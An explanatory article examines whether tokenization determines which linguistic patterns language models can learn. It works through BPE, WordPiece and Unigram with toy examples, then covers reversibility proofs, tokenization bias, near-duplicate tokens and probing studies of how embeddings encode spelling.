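# Does tokenization determine which linguistic patterns a language model can learn?

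## What does a language model see of a word?

Tokenization splits written text into tokens, most of which are common words or fragments of words. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write by picking one probable token after another. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text using a fixed list of tokens, called the vocabulary, which developers normally settle before they train the model. The model receives one number for each token instead of its letters.

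People who know English know which letters can stand together, how to form a plural, and which invented names sound English. A tokenizer can remove such patterns from a model's input by splitting a word in an awkward place or not splitting it at all. Some researchers conclude that the tokenizer decides what a model can learn about words, while others find that models recover much of the information that tokenization hides. The question has been hard to settle partly because, as Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) point out in *TokSuite*, two models with different tokenizers usually also differ in training data, training time and design, so nobody can tell which of these differences caused a given result.

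### From characters to numbers

A reader sees "Hello world" as ten letters and a space. *Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018) lists five ways to split this text into tokens with the same vocabulary. Three of them are below, with underscores for spaces, including one the tokenizer adds before the first word.

| Tokens | Numbers the model receives |
|---|---|
| _Hell + o + _world | 13586, 137, 255 |
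| _H + ello + _world | 320, 7363, 255 |
| _H + el + l + o + _ + world | 320, 585, 356, 137, 7, 12295 |

A tokenizer normally splits a given text the same way every time, so a model would receive only one of these rows. "World" is 255 with a space attached and 12295 without one, and nobody could tell from the numbers alone that both tokens contain the same five letters. The numbers are only labels, so a developer could renumber the whole vocabulary without changing the model's behavior, as long as everything indexed by the numbers was updated to match.

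The model uses each token's number to look up a row in a table. The row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. If the vocabulary has |V| tokens and each embedding has d numbers, the table E has |V| rows and d columns, and token i enters the model as the row E_i. Sato and Sasano (2026) trained a small model, nanoGPT, with d = 768 for the experiments in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* The rows usually start out random, so anything they later contain about a token's meaning, grammar or spelling comes from training.

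Training works by prediction. From the embeddings of the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. After "Hello world" it might give 0.3 to an exclamation mark and 0.000001 to "_parsley". The training program then checks which token really came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers, embeddings included, so that this token would have received a somewhat higher probability. It repeats this over billions of tokens. The probability of a whole text t₁, t₂, …, tₙ is the product of the separate predictions:

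P(t₁ … tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Every factor in that product concerns tokens. Letters appear nowhere in it, unless a token happens to be a single letter.

### How a tokenizer decides where to cut

Developers of language models have settled on dividing text into subwords, tokens that may be shorter than a word and are chosen statistically. *Words and Tokens* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) argues against using whole words because many writing systems, including Chinese and Thai, put no spaces between them, and because the number of possible words is unlimited. The number of different words in a text grows a little faster than the square root of its length, so a model with a fixed list of words would keep running into unknown ones. Single characters avoid that problem but make the sequences much longer and training slower. Morphemes, the smallest parts of words that carry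 meaning or grammatical function, are about the right size, but they are hard to define and to separate consistently across languages.

The most common method is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a way to compress files. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to split words into smaller units. The paper's code comes with a toy corpus small enough to work through by hand: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The procedure starts with single characters plus a mark for the end of a word, written here as a dot (·). It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and counts again.

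In the first round, the pairs e + s, s + t and t + · each occur nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". The code breaks the tie by taking the pair it encountered first.

| Merge | Pair joined | Count | low (5) | lower (2) | newest (6) | widest (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | l o w · | l o w e r · | n e w e s t · | w i d e s t · |
| 1 | e + s | 9 | l o w · | l o w e r · | n e w es t · | w i d es t · |
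| 2 | es + t | 9 | l o w · | l o w e r · | n e w est · | w i d est · |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | l o w · | l o w e r · | n e w est· | w i d est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo w · | lo w e r · | n e w est· | w i d est· |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low · | low e r · | n e w est· | w i d est· |

To split a new word, the tokenizer breaks it into characters and applies the same merges in the same order. For example, "lowest" does not occur in the corpus. It begins as l o w e s t ·. The first three merges produce est· and the next two produce low. The result is low + est·, the same division a linguist would make.

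It would be a mistake to read much into that, because nothing in the procedure refers to meaning. The same merges cut "west" into w + est·, although "west" is not a superlative. "Lower", which did occur in the corpus, is still low + e + r + · after five merges, because it occurs only twice, too rarely for its ending to be merged. If the procedure continues, merges six to eight build ne, new and then newest· as a single symbol. The superlative ending is then a separate token in "lowest", which never occurred in the corpus, but not in "newest", the most frequent word there.

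Real tokenizers differ from the toy one mainly in scale. The only setting a developer has to choose is the number of merges. Vocabularies now range from about 50,000 tokens to 200,000 or more, so most common English words are single tokens.

WordPiece, the method behind Google's BERT model, also builds tokens by merging, but it chooses pairs by a different criterion. Google never released the training code, so the formula given in Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization* is a best guess. It divides the count of a pair by the product of the counts of its parts, which favours symbols that seldom occur apart. In the toy corpus, i and d occur three times each, always side by side, and score 3 / (3 × 3) = 0.33. The pair e + s, BPE's first choice, scores 9 / (17 × 9) = 0.06 because e also occurs in many other places. WordPiece also splits words differently from BPE. It takes the longest token in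 the vocabulary that matches the start of the word, then does the same with the remainder until the whole word is split. In an example from Hugging Face, this rule splits "hugs" into hug + s, which isolates the plural ending, whereas replaying the merges as BPE does would give hu + gs from the same vocabulary.

Unigram, which Kudo introduced, runs in the opposite direction. It starts from a very large list of candidate tokens, estimates a probability for each, works out how much worse the list would account for the corpus without any given token, discards the least useful fifth or so, and repeats until the list is short enough. Single characters always stay. The probability of a cut is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the tokenizer chooses the most probable cut. Suppose "book" has probability 0.01 and "s" 0.05. Then book + s has probability 0.0005, and the word stays in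 two pieces unless "books" is itself a token with a probability above 0.0005. Because Unigram ranks all possible cuts, a developer can also draw different ones at random during training, so that the model meets both "books" and book + s. (SentencePiece, a name that often turns up beside these three, is a software package that offers BPE and Unigram, as *Between words and characters* (2021), a survey of the field, takes care to explain.)

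Before any of these methods runs, most tokenizers apply pre-tokenization, which splits the text by simple rules chosen by people, usually at spaces and punctuation. No token can cross a split, so "New York" cannot become one token under the usual rules, however often it occurs. Altıntaş and colleagues note that the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-2 always separates "we'll" into we + 'll, while that of BLOOM, a multilingual model, does not. They also note that GPT-4's tokenizer breaks long numbers into groups of three digits, so 1337 becomes 133 + 7.

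A tokenizer's smallest unit can be a character or a byte. A tokenizer that starts from the characters in its training text has to replace any character missing from that text with a catch-all "unknown" token. Starting from bytes avoids this, because computers store all text as bytes, of which there are only 256. The usual encoding, UTF-8, uses one byte for a plain English letter, two for ñ and three for most Chinese characters. GPT-2 and many later models use byte-level BPE, which starts from the 256 bytes and then merges them into subwords as before. Despite the similar name, a byte-level model such as Google's ByT5 does no merging and takes the bytes themselves as input. Its input therefore contains the full spelling of each word, but its sequences are much longer.

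### Three kinds of pattern inside words

The patterns in dispute belong to three different systems, and tokenization bears on each in its own way.

Orthography is the set of spelling conventions of a written language. English words can end in ck, as "back" and "duck" do, but none begins with it. Sato and Sasano mention similar restrictions on dge and tch. These patterns concern only letters, so representing "duck" as a single token hides the evidence for the ck pattern.

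Morphology is the study of how morphemes make up words. "Book" is one morpheme, and "books" is two, the root book and the plural -s. Jurafsky and Martin segment a whole sentence as "Doc work-ed care-ful-ly wash-ing the glass-es." The plural is -es in "glasses" but -s in "books", and linguists call such variants of one morpheme allomorphs. "A" and "an" are also allomorphs, and the choice between them depends on the next word's sound rather than its spelling, as in "an hour" and "a university". Morphemes don't divide this cleanly in every language. In the Russian word *stolom*, a form of "table", the ending -om marks both case and number and can't be split into a part for each.

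Phonotactics is the set of restrictions on which sounds may follow one another. Neither "blick" nor "bnick" is an English word, but English speakers accept only "blick" as a possible one, because no English word begins with the sound b followed directly by n. Spelling reflects these restrictions only loosely. "Knee" begins with the letters k and n, a sequence English speakers do not pronounce at the start of a word. A model trained on text alone is therefore two steps removed from phonotactic patterns, because letters record sounds imperfectly and tokens hide the letters.

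### The same plural, visible and hidden

Altıntaş and colleagues use the word "dogs" to show why it matters where a tokenizer splits a word. Suppose a vocabulary gives "dog" the number 900, "cat" 731 and "s" 12. If the tokenizer splits the plurals in two, the model receives "dogs" as 900, 12 and "cats" as 731, 12. The 12 also appears after hundreds of other nouns, so the model can use what it learns about 12 after one noun, such as that a verb like "are" may follow, after all the others. It can also reuse in "dogs" what it has learned about 900 from "dog".

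Now suppose that "dogs" and "cats" are frequent enough to have their own tokens, 4471 and 2086. These numbers have nothing in common with each other or with 900 and 731, the tokens for "dog" and "cat". A model can still learn that 4471 relates to 900 as 2086 relates to 731, because both plurals occur after "these" and "many" and before "are", and training tends to give tokens with similar surroundings similar embeddings. The surrounding words provide much less evidence that both plurals end in the letter s. Models do learn much of this kind of spelling information, but they have to get it indirectly, from sources other than the token.

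A tokenizer can also make a worse kind of cut, inside a word's root. Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor (2025), in *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages*, contrast book + s with boo + ks, where neither piece is a morpheme of the word. Morphological alignment is the degree to which a tokenizer's boundaries fall on morpheme boundaries.

One vocabulary will usually treat different words in all three ways, and may treat the same word in two. Jurafsky and Martin show that the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o keeps "anyhow" as one token in the middle of a sentence but splits it into two, "Any" and "how", at the beginning. Whether a pattern is visible can therefore depend on a word's frequency, its capitalization, or whether a space comes before it.

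### How researchers measure what a model has learned

Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, describes only the tokenizer. Jurafsky and Martin ran a Spanish sentence from a recipe through a tokenizer trained mostly on English and got 33 tokens for 16 words, a fertility of about two, with *hondo* ("deep") split into h + ondo. The tokenizer kept every word of the English translation whole. Measuring fertility requires knowing what counts as a word, so it is hard to apply to languages written without spaces, such as Mandarin, Thai and Khmer.

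A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a language model's internal states, for example to tell from a token's embedding whether the token contains the letter "a". If the probe does better than chance on tokens it was not trained on, the embeddings hold some information about that letter. The probe cannot show whether the model uses that information.

Surprisal measures how unexpected a piece of text is to a model. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the text, usually measured in bits, so a token with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. The surprisals of successive tokens add up because their probabilities multiply. If a model gives "dog" a probability of 1/4 and then "s" a probability of 1/2, the word "dogs" has a surprisal of 2 + 1 = 3 bits. Words can therefore be compared even when the tokenizer splits them into different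 numbers of tokens.

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in one respect, where one follows a rule and the other breaks it, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". Researchers check which text the model assigns a higher probability. A nonce word is an invented word, such as "wug". A model may have seen "dogs" a million times in training and memorized it, but if it continues "one wug, two" with "wugs", it has applied the plural pattern to a word whose plural it could not have memorized.

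### Represented, learned, used

People who argue about tokenization often have different questions in mind, and evidence that answers one of them can leave the others open.

A model can represent a pattern if some setting of its internal numbers would make its output follow the pattern. This is possible for "dogs" even as a single token, because an embedding is a row in a table whose values can be set freely, so the row for 4471 can encode that the word is plural and ends in s. But a model cannot recover a distinction that the tokenizer removes. For example, Altıntaş and colleagues note that the tokenizer of Google's T5 model cannot represent curly braces, which many programming languages depend on.

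Most of the dispute is about a harder question, whether a model can learn the pattern from a finite amount of text. When the plural ending is a separate token, every regular plural in the corpus provides evidence about that token, but when each plural word is a single token, the evidence for it comes only from its own occurrences, which may be few if the word is rare. In both cases, some setting of the model's internal numbers would capture the pattern, but the training text may be enough to find it in one case and not the other. More text or a larger model could change the answer.

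A probe may find that a word's embedding records its letters even though the same model misspells the word when prompted to spell it. Conversely, a model may produce correct plurals for familiar nouns from memory, without applying a general rule about -s. Only tests of the model's behaviour, preferably on words absent from its training data, can show whether it uses the letter information or applies the rule.

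## Can a tokenizer make a pattern impossible to learn?

Some researchers hold that the damage a tokenizer does is permanent. Antall and Saha (2026), in *Does Morphological Correctness Matter for Tokenization?*, call this the irreversibility argument and trace it to work by Bostrom and Durrett in 2020 and by Park and colleagues in 2021. On this view, a tokenizer "fixes the alphabet in which a model perceives its input". If splitting the text destroys a contrast, even a larger model cannot recover it, which puts languages whose grammar depends on such contrasts at a lasting disadvantage. Antall and Saha's own test on Tagalog did not support the argument. A tokenizer that kept word roots whole improved translation, but a deliberately scrambled analysis helped about as much.

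A model cannot respond to a difference that its input does not contain. Giving "dogs" the single number 4471 hides the plural ending from the model but does not destroy it, because anyone with the vocabulary list can look up 4471 and read the s.

### Hidden contrasts and deleted ones

Most tokenizers are reversible. *What Language is This?* (2026) describes the mapping from text to tokens as typically injective, meaning that no two texts produce the same sequence of tokens. A second function can therefore recover the exact original text, usually by looking up each token's string and joining the strings.

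Because tokenization is reversible, a program could turn the tokens back into letters and then compute any property that it could compute from the original text. A model's embeddings could record spelling, such as the final s of "dogs". If they happened to record every token's spelling, a large enough model could respond to any contrast that a model reading letters could.

Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundations of Tokenization*, give the exact condition. They treat a tokenizer as a pair of maps, an encoder τ from texts to token sequences and a decoder κ in the other direction. Let p\* be the true distribution of texts in a language. Encoding those texts produces a distribution τp\* over token sequences, which is what the model tries to learn. Suppose that it comes ever closer to τp\* as the training data grow. Gastaldi and colleagues prove that its decoded output then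 converges on the true distribution if and only if

κτp\* = p\*

Encoding and then decoding the language must leave the probability of every text unchanged. A tokenizer that always returns the original text meets this condition for every possible language, no matter where it splits words. For example, it can split "books" into "boo" and "ks" or keep it as a single token.

A tokenizer that lowercases its input makes capitalization impossible to learn. Suppose a language consists of two texts, "us" with probability 0.9 and "US" with probability 0.1. Lowercasing turns both into the same token, which has probability 1. A model that learned this distribution perfectly would write "us" every time, and more data would not help, because the training sequences don't record which texts were capitalized.

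Gastaldi and colleagues list other steps with the same effect, such as stripping accents, removing punctuation and making all whitespace alike. Developers often apply these steps before the main method runs, so even a lossless method can be part of a tokenizer that loses information. Some of the lost information is grammatical. In written Spanish, only the accent distinguishes *hablo* ("I speak") from *habló* ("she spoke"), so if a tokenizer strips accents, the model has to infer the person and tense from the surrounding words. The catch-all "unknown" token also removes contrasts, because it replaces different characters, such as curly braces in T5, with the same token.

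Unicode normalization also removes a distinction. This is usually harmless, but it can cause errors if done at the wrong step. Computers can store é either as one character or as an e followed by a separate accent, and a common form of normalization called NFC combines the two parts where it can. Antall and Saha built a tokenizer that takes infixes (affixes placed inside a root) out of Tagalog words and records each infix's position so that it can go back in the same place. At first the program measured the position before it normalized the text. If a character earlier in the word was stored in two parts, normalization shifted everything after it, and the infix went back in the wrong place. About one line in 2,000 came out with a plausible-looking wrong word until they changed the program to normalize first.

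### Swapping the spellings of two words

Converting tokens back into text requires the vocabulary list, which the model never receives. Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* that token numbers are arbitrary, so a model begins training with no indication that "now" and "Now" are related.

1. Suppose that a tokenizer gives every word exactly one token, and that "dog" is 900 and "cat" is 731.
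2. Imagine a second English in which people spell the word for the animal that barks c-a-t and the word for the animal that purrs d-o-g. Nothing else is different, so every book in this English is one of our books with the two spellings exchanged.
3. The second English needs its own tokenizer. Since the numbers are arbitrary, let it give 900 to "cat" and 731 to "dog".
4. A sentence about a barking animal now turns into the same numbers in both Englishes. So does every other sentence, and the two training sets are identical.
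5. Identical training sets, with the same starting values and settings, produce identical models. Nothing in the model can depend on whether the animal that barks is spelled d-o-g or c-a-t.

The same reasoning applies to any reshuffling of spellings across the whole vocabulary. It leaves open two ways that such a model could get information about spelling, so it doesn't prove that the model can learn nothing about letters.

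One is the correlation between a word's spelling and its use. In real English, words that end in -ly are mostly adverbs, and words that follow "these" mostly end in s. Someone who knew the spellings of half the vocabulary could notice that the adverbs have similar embeddings and guess that the adverbs in the other half end in -ly too. This works only where spelling correlates with grammar or meaning. It wouldn't show which of "dog" and "cat" starts with d, because the meaning of "dog" doesn't suggest that letter.

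The other is text that depends on spelling. Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "dog is spelled d, o, g", with a token for each letter. In the second English, token 900 would come before the letters c, a, t, and the two training sets would no longer match. Alphabetical lists have a similar effect, because the word for the animal that barks comes after "cow" in our English and before it in the second.

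Real tokenizers give a model more information about letters than this, because they split some words into several tokens. Sato and Sasano trained models on scrambled text to separate the possible sources of this information, and found that both tokenization itself and the links between form and meaning contribute.

### When A can never follow A

A model can learn everything about its tokens and still give an absurd answer to a question about letters. *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* (Phan, Havasi and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a language of two letters, A and B, in which each letter depends only on the one before it (a first-order Markov chain). For illustration, suppose that after an A, the next letter is A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and that after a B, each letter has probability 0.5.

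The vocabulary contains three tokens, AA, A and B, and the tokenizer always takes the longest match. It cuts AABABAAAB into AA + B + A + B + AA + A + B. Whenever two As are available it joins them, so the single token A appears only where the next letter is B. The probabilities of the next token follow from those of the letters:

| Previous token | Next is AA | Next is A | Next is B |
|---|---|---|---|
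| AA | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

For example, the token A follows AA only if the next letter is A and the one after that is B, which has probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

After AA, the model correctly predicts A as the next letter with probability 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. But if someone types a single A and asks what comes next, the model receives the token A. A perfectly trained model then predicts B with certainty, although a second A is more than twice as likely in this language. Phan and colleagues stress that more training data would not correct this, because the model's prediction about the tokens is already right. The error comes from treating the letter A and the token A as the same evidence.

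The letter probabilities are still there to recover. A text that begins with the letter A may begin with either the token A or the token AA. Suppose that half of all texts begin with the letter A. Then the first token is AA with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and A with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Only the token AA gives a text that begins with two As, so

P(second letter is A | first letter is A) = 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15) = 0.7

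*Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (Phan, Amos and colleagues, 2024) extends this to any string and any deterministic tokenizer. To find the probability that a text begins with a given string, the method lists every token sequence that covers the string, where the last token starts inside the string but may run past its end. It keeps only the sequences that the tokenizer could produce and adds up their probabilities. Dividing the total for "hello" by the total for "hell" gives the probability that "o" comes after "hell". The method needs some extra runs of the model but no further training.

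In the earlier paper, Phan and colleagues tested their correction on a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They gave it a vocabulary of eight tokens and trained it on a two-letter language in which each letter's probability depended on the previous three letters. Prompting the model directly gave badly skewed estimates of the next letter's probabilities, including zeros for letters that were possible. The corrected estimates matched the true probabilities.

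Real tokenizers have the same problem. Llama 2's tokenizer keeps "hello" as one token but splits "hellow" into h + ellow, so the token "hello" is evidence that the next letter is not w. This distorts any experiment that has a model predict one letter at a time, and causes problems for programmers whose prompts stop in the middle of a token. Phan and colleagues' correction improved results by 18% on tests of filling gaps in code.

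The earlier paper suggests that models implicitly learn information about characters even though they train only on tokens. That fairly describes the two-letter experiment, but recovering letter probabilities from a model does not show that the model can spell, because the correction itself supplies the spelling of each token. If a researcher applied the correction to the model that could not distinguish the two Englishes, the output would be d-o-g or c-a-t depending on which vocabulary list the researcher used.

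### What one vocabulary entry changes

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, measured how much the choice of tokens affects real models. They asked how the probability of the letters h-e-l-l-o would change if the vocabulary had no token "hello" and the tokenizer had to use he + llo. For a subword v, let Y₁(v) be the log-probability that a model assigns to the characters of v, averaged over the contexts where they occur, if v was in the vocabulary during training. Let Y₀(v) be the same quantity for a model trained without v. The causal effect of including v is the difference:

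ψ(v) = Y₁(v) − Y₀(v)

They prove that ψ(v) is zero if training always produces a perfect model. The proof relies on reversibility. A perfect model gives every text its true probability, which depends on the language and not on the tokenizer, so the two terms are equal.

At the other extreme, suppose an untrained model gives each token in a vocabulary of size |V| the same probability, 1/|V|. The characters of "hello" then have a probability of about 1/|V| as one token and 1/|V|² as two. The difference between the logarithms is log |V|, and it is larger if the word needs three tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the single token starts out 32,000 times more probable than the pair, a difference of 10.4 nats, only because it is one token instead of two. (A nat is the unit of surprisal when the logarithm is natural, and equals about 1.44 bits.)

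Measuring the effect in a trained model is hard because any one model was trained either with "hello" in its vocabulary or without it. Training a new model for every subword would take too much compute, and comparing words inside the vocabulary with words outside it would mislead, since tokenizers favor frequent strings. Lesci and colleagues instead compared subwords just before and just after the vocabulary's cutoff. BPE adds tokens one at a time, and the point where the list ends is arbitrary. The token in place 31,990 is therefore much like the candidate in place 32,010, but the first gets its own number and the tokenizer splits the second.

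They therefore ranked 320,000 tokens, kept the first 32,000 as the vocabulary, and trained a model on English text. They then plotted log-probability against rank for about 5,000 subwords around rank 32,000 and fitted a line that could jump at the cut-off. If subwords on the two sides are otherwise alike, the jump is the effect of being in the vocabulary. Economists use the same method, called regression discontinuity, to study, for example, what happens to students who score just above or just below an exam threshold.

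In a model with 57 million non-embedding parameters, the characters' average log-probability was −7.72 with their own token and an estimated −10.60 without it. This gap of 2.88 nats means the characters were about 17 times more probable when they had their own token. With WordPiece the gap was 2.51 nats. In a model with 850 million parameters it was about 1 nat, a factor of 2.7.

The gap fell steeply during the first 2,000 training steps but then grew slowly until training ended at 50,000 steps, although the theorem might lead one to expect it to close. It also didn't shrink over training in the largest models, and it differed little between models with 340 million and 850 million parameters. A vocabulary of 8,000 gave a smaller effect than one of 32,000, possibly because strings near the smaller cut-off are more common, so the model gets more practice with the ones it sees in pieces. All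 these models are tiny by current standards, so the size of the effect in a leading chatbot is unknown.

A factor of 17 is too large to dismiss, but it is odd evidence for the irreversibility argument, because the model does better with the single token, which hides the letters. This is probably because the experiment measures how well a model predicts one particular string, whereas the argument is about patterns that many words share. Lesci and colleagues suggest that a token for "play" may help the model with that word and make it harder to apply what it has learned about "play" to "plays", though their experiments did not test this.

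### When the model sees only a short stretch of text

A reversible change of units can make a pattern impossible to learn if the predictor sees only a fixed window of preceding symbols. In *Effective Context in Transformers*, Fesharaki, Rami and Tchamkerten (2026) prove that writing the same text in smaller units can make such a predictor's best possible prediction worse, even if the window grows in proportion.

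In their example, a language has four letters, a, b, c and d, written in bits as 00, 01, 10 and 11. Each letter depends only on the one before, and the predictor uses the last three bits, which always include one complete letter. If those bits are 101, the last two may be a complete b, so that the next bit starts a new letter, or the first two may be a complete c, so that the last bit is the start of another c or a d. The right prediction may differ between the two cases, but the predictor has to give the same one in both, however much it is trained. Part of the extra loss comes from history that the window cuts off, and this part disappears once the window is long enough. The rest comes from not knowing the position within a letter, and it may remain however long the window is.

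Larger units have the opposite effect. In a language of bits where each bit depended on the previous twelve, a transformer reading bits needed a window of twelve to reach the best possible prediction. After tokenization, the same architecture needed a window of fewer tokens, since one token can cover several bits. Fesharaki and colleagues also measured real tokenizers on Wikipedia text and estimated that a window of 128 tokens reliably covers three to five times that many characters.

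So the limit is real, but it favors tokens over letters and bytes. It also matters little for patterns inside words, because these span only a few letters and the context windows of current models hold many thousands of tokens. The proofs concern the best possible predictor and don't establish whether training would find it.

### The price in training text

Words with several alternative tokens, such as "world" with and without a space before it, offer a way to measure how much extra text a model needs to learn what tokenization obscures. With capitals as well, one word can take as many as six forms, according to *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (2026), and the evidence about the word is divided among those forms. Schäfer and colleagues found that near-duplicate tokens, which differ only in a space, capitalization or a plural ending, make up 35% to 46% of the vocabularies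 of several well-known models, including Llama 2 and Claude 2.1.

To measure the worst case, they took a vocabulary of 16,000 tokens and gave every token a duplicate with a different number. Each time a token occurred in the training text, they used either the original or the duplicate, chosen at random with equal probability. The two were interchangeable, but the model could learn this only from the contexts in which they appeared. The table gives the results for a small GPT-style model as perplexity, a measure of average surprisal on new text in which lower is better. For the model trained with duplicates, they added the probabilities of each token and its duplicate to make the comparison fair.

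| Vocabulary | Share of the training text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 21.9 |
| Normal | 85% | 22.6 |
| Normal | 50% | 25.3 |
| Every token twinned | 100% | 22.7 |

The twinned model performed roughly like a normal model trained on 85% of the text, so it needed about 17% more text to catch up. If it had never connected the twins, it would have seen each token half as often and might have done about as badly as a model trained on half the text. A model three times the size needed about the same proportion of extra text. The embeddings of twins had become similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means they point in the same direction), and the similarity was higher for frequent tokens. When Schäfer and colleagues trained the model further on language-understanding tasks using only one twin of each pair, it did equally well on the other.

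They estimate that a vocabulary with about 40% duplicates, as in real models, reduces data efficiency by at most about 10%. In their experiments, merging real near duplicates such as "now" and "Now" into one token generally led to worse performance than keeping them separate and leaving the model to learn the connection. A capital often marks the start of a sentence or a name, and merging deletes that information. *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* proposes marking capitals and word boundaries explicitly, which lets the forms share a token and still allows exact reconstruction of the text.

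Tokenization also determines what a model is trained to predict. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) reports on small transformers trained to add three-digit numbers. The models had the same design and training data, but some handled each number as a single token and others as separate digits, and this difference alone changed how well they did. When the researchers varied the input and output tokens separately, most of the effect came from the output. Something similar could happen with words, because a model that has to produce dog + s gets a separate correction for the s each time, whereas a model that produces "dogs" in one step does not. But addition is very different from grammar, and the experiment does not show that plurals work this way.

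A reversible tokenizer rules out very few patterns as far as representation goes, but it affects how many examples a model needs to learn them. Schäfer and colleagues' 17% is an average, and the effect probably varies widely between words, since the embeddings of rare twins stayed further apart than those of common ones. BPE softens this effect. Its whole-word tokens hide a word's structure completely, but they go mainly to frequent words, for which the model has the most evidence. Rare words are usually split into pieces, and how easily the model learns their structure depends heavily on whether the split is useful, such as book + s, or accidental, such as boo + ks.

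## How do models learn the letters inside a token?

A model receives "cats" as a single number rather than four letters, but its embedding for the word often encodes the spelling anyway. Two papers presented in 2022 showed this. In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) trained a probe to spell out a token from its embedding. After training on 32,000 tokens, the probe spelled about a third of unseen tokens exactly right for GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT), and 41% for an Arabic model. When they gave it random numbers in place of embeddings, it spelled none correctly.

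Some of this success came from related words, since a probe trained on "dog" can guess "dogs". Itzhak and Levy therefore filtered the training set, removing the 20 tokens most similar to each test token and any other form of the same word. The probe still spelled 16% to 20% of the test tokens perfectly.

In *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know*, Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) used an easier test. They trained a separate yes-or-no probe for each letter to predict whether a token contains it. For GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, they reported an average F1 score of 93.7, compared with about 50 for random embeddings. F1 is a measure of accuracy that penalizes both misses and false alarms. Sato and Sasano, who later repeated the test, argue that the paper's averages describe only the letter z. Rare letters like z were the easiest, while the GPT-J probes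 scored between 83 and 86 for vowels.

A model that receives tokens as numbers might learn their letters from alphabetical lists, but these would mainly help with first letters, and the probe detected first letters only slightly more often than second ones (95.2% against 94.5%). The model might also memorize passages that spell words out, but that would favor common words, and the probe did no better on those. Kaushal and Mahowald found more support for two other explanations.

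One way models may learn a token's letters is through the link between spelling and grammar, as in adverbs that end in -ly. About 12% of English words contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do. A probe that received only grammatical categories, such as a token's likely part of speech, scored 61, which is better than chance but far below the score with full embeddings.

The other is inconsistent tokenization. GPT-J's tokenizer keeps "dictionary" whole after a space but splits it into d + ictionary without one, and it splits the misspelling "dicionary" into d + icion + ary. These sequences share no token except d, yet they occur in similar contexts. Knowing the letters would let a model connect all of them at once, including splits it has never seen. Kaushal and Mahowald estimated that a long word has over 200 splits in a large corpus, counting inflections and misspellings. They tested the idea on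 simple word embeddings by splitting some words at random. Splitting 5% of words raised the probe's score from 63 to 66. Splitting 50% lowered it to 62, probably because each token then occurred too rarely in their small corpus.

### Separating letters from length

A ten-letter token is much more likely to contain an e than a three-letter one. Embeddings hold information about length, because short tokens are often common function words such as "of". A probe could therefore beat chance by answering yes for long tokens, without detecting any letters. To prevent this, Sato and Sasano matched the lengths of tokens with and without each letter. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 50%.

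| Model | Lengths not matched | Lengths matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 88.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-2 | 79.4 | 75.5 |
| BERT | 69.1 | 67.1 |
| nanoGPT (their own) | 69.6 | 66.7 |
| BERT-Tiny (their own) | 63.3 | 60.8 |

Length accounted for only two to four points, so the embeddings contain information about letters. They contain less of it for longer tokens. In nanoGPT, accuracy was 80% for tokens of up to three letters, 67% for five letters and 62% for seven or more. Kaushal and Mahowald found a similar decline in GPT-J and suggested that the embedding of a long token has to hold more information.

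### Two kinds of scrambled English

To find out where the information comes from, Sato and Sasano trained nanoGPT on altered versions of a large collection of web text. In one version, they replaced each vocabulary item with a fixed random string, so "She" always became "wij", while "dreams" and "dreaming" became "gkaswd" and "qwdmfans". The sentences kept their grammar and meaning, but a word's spelling was no longer related to its use.

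In the other version, they replaced every letter at random each time it occurred, so "she" might be "xwe" in one place and "dmj" in the next. This destroyed the words as well as their spelling. They trained models on each corpus, once with BPE and once with every whole word as one token.

| Tokens | Normal English | Fixed random strings | Every letter randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 66.7 | 53.8 | 58.2 |
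| Whole words | 61.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

With whole words as tokens, the probe scored at chance on both altered corpora, as expected from the argument about swapping the spellings of "dog" and "cat". With the same kind of model on normal English, it scored 61.2%, so some information about letters comes from how words are used.

The 58.2% in the top row is more surprising, because Sato and Sasano had expected about 50%. The text was random, so the information must have come from the tokenizer. The probe did worse on the fixed random strings, although that corpus has more structure, probably because its words repeat and BPE can merge common ones into single tokens. In fully random text, BPE can build only short tokens. On normal English, too, the model learned more about letters with BPE than with whole words. Splitting words gives a model evidence about their spelling, even if the splits are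 not meaningful.

### Clues at the token boundaries

The order of BPE's merges determines which letters can meet at a boundary between tokens. In the toy corpus of "newest" and "widest", the first merge joins e and s, so within a word, a token ending in e never comes directly before one beginning with s. The model can learn that one group of tokens never directly precedes another, and the tokens in each group share a letter.

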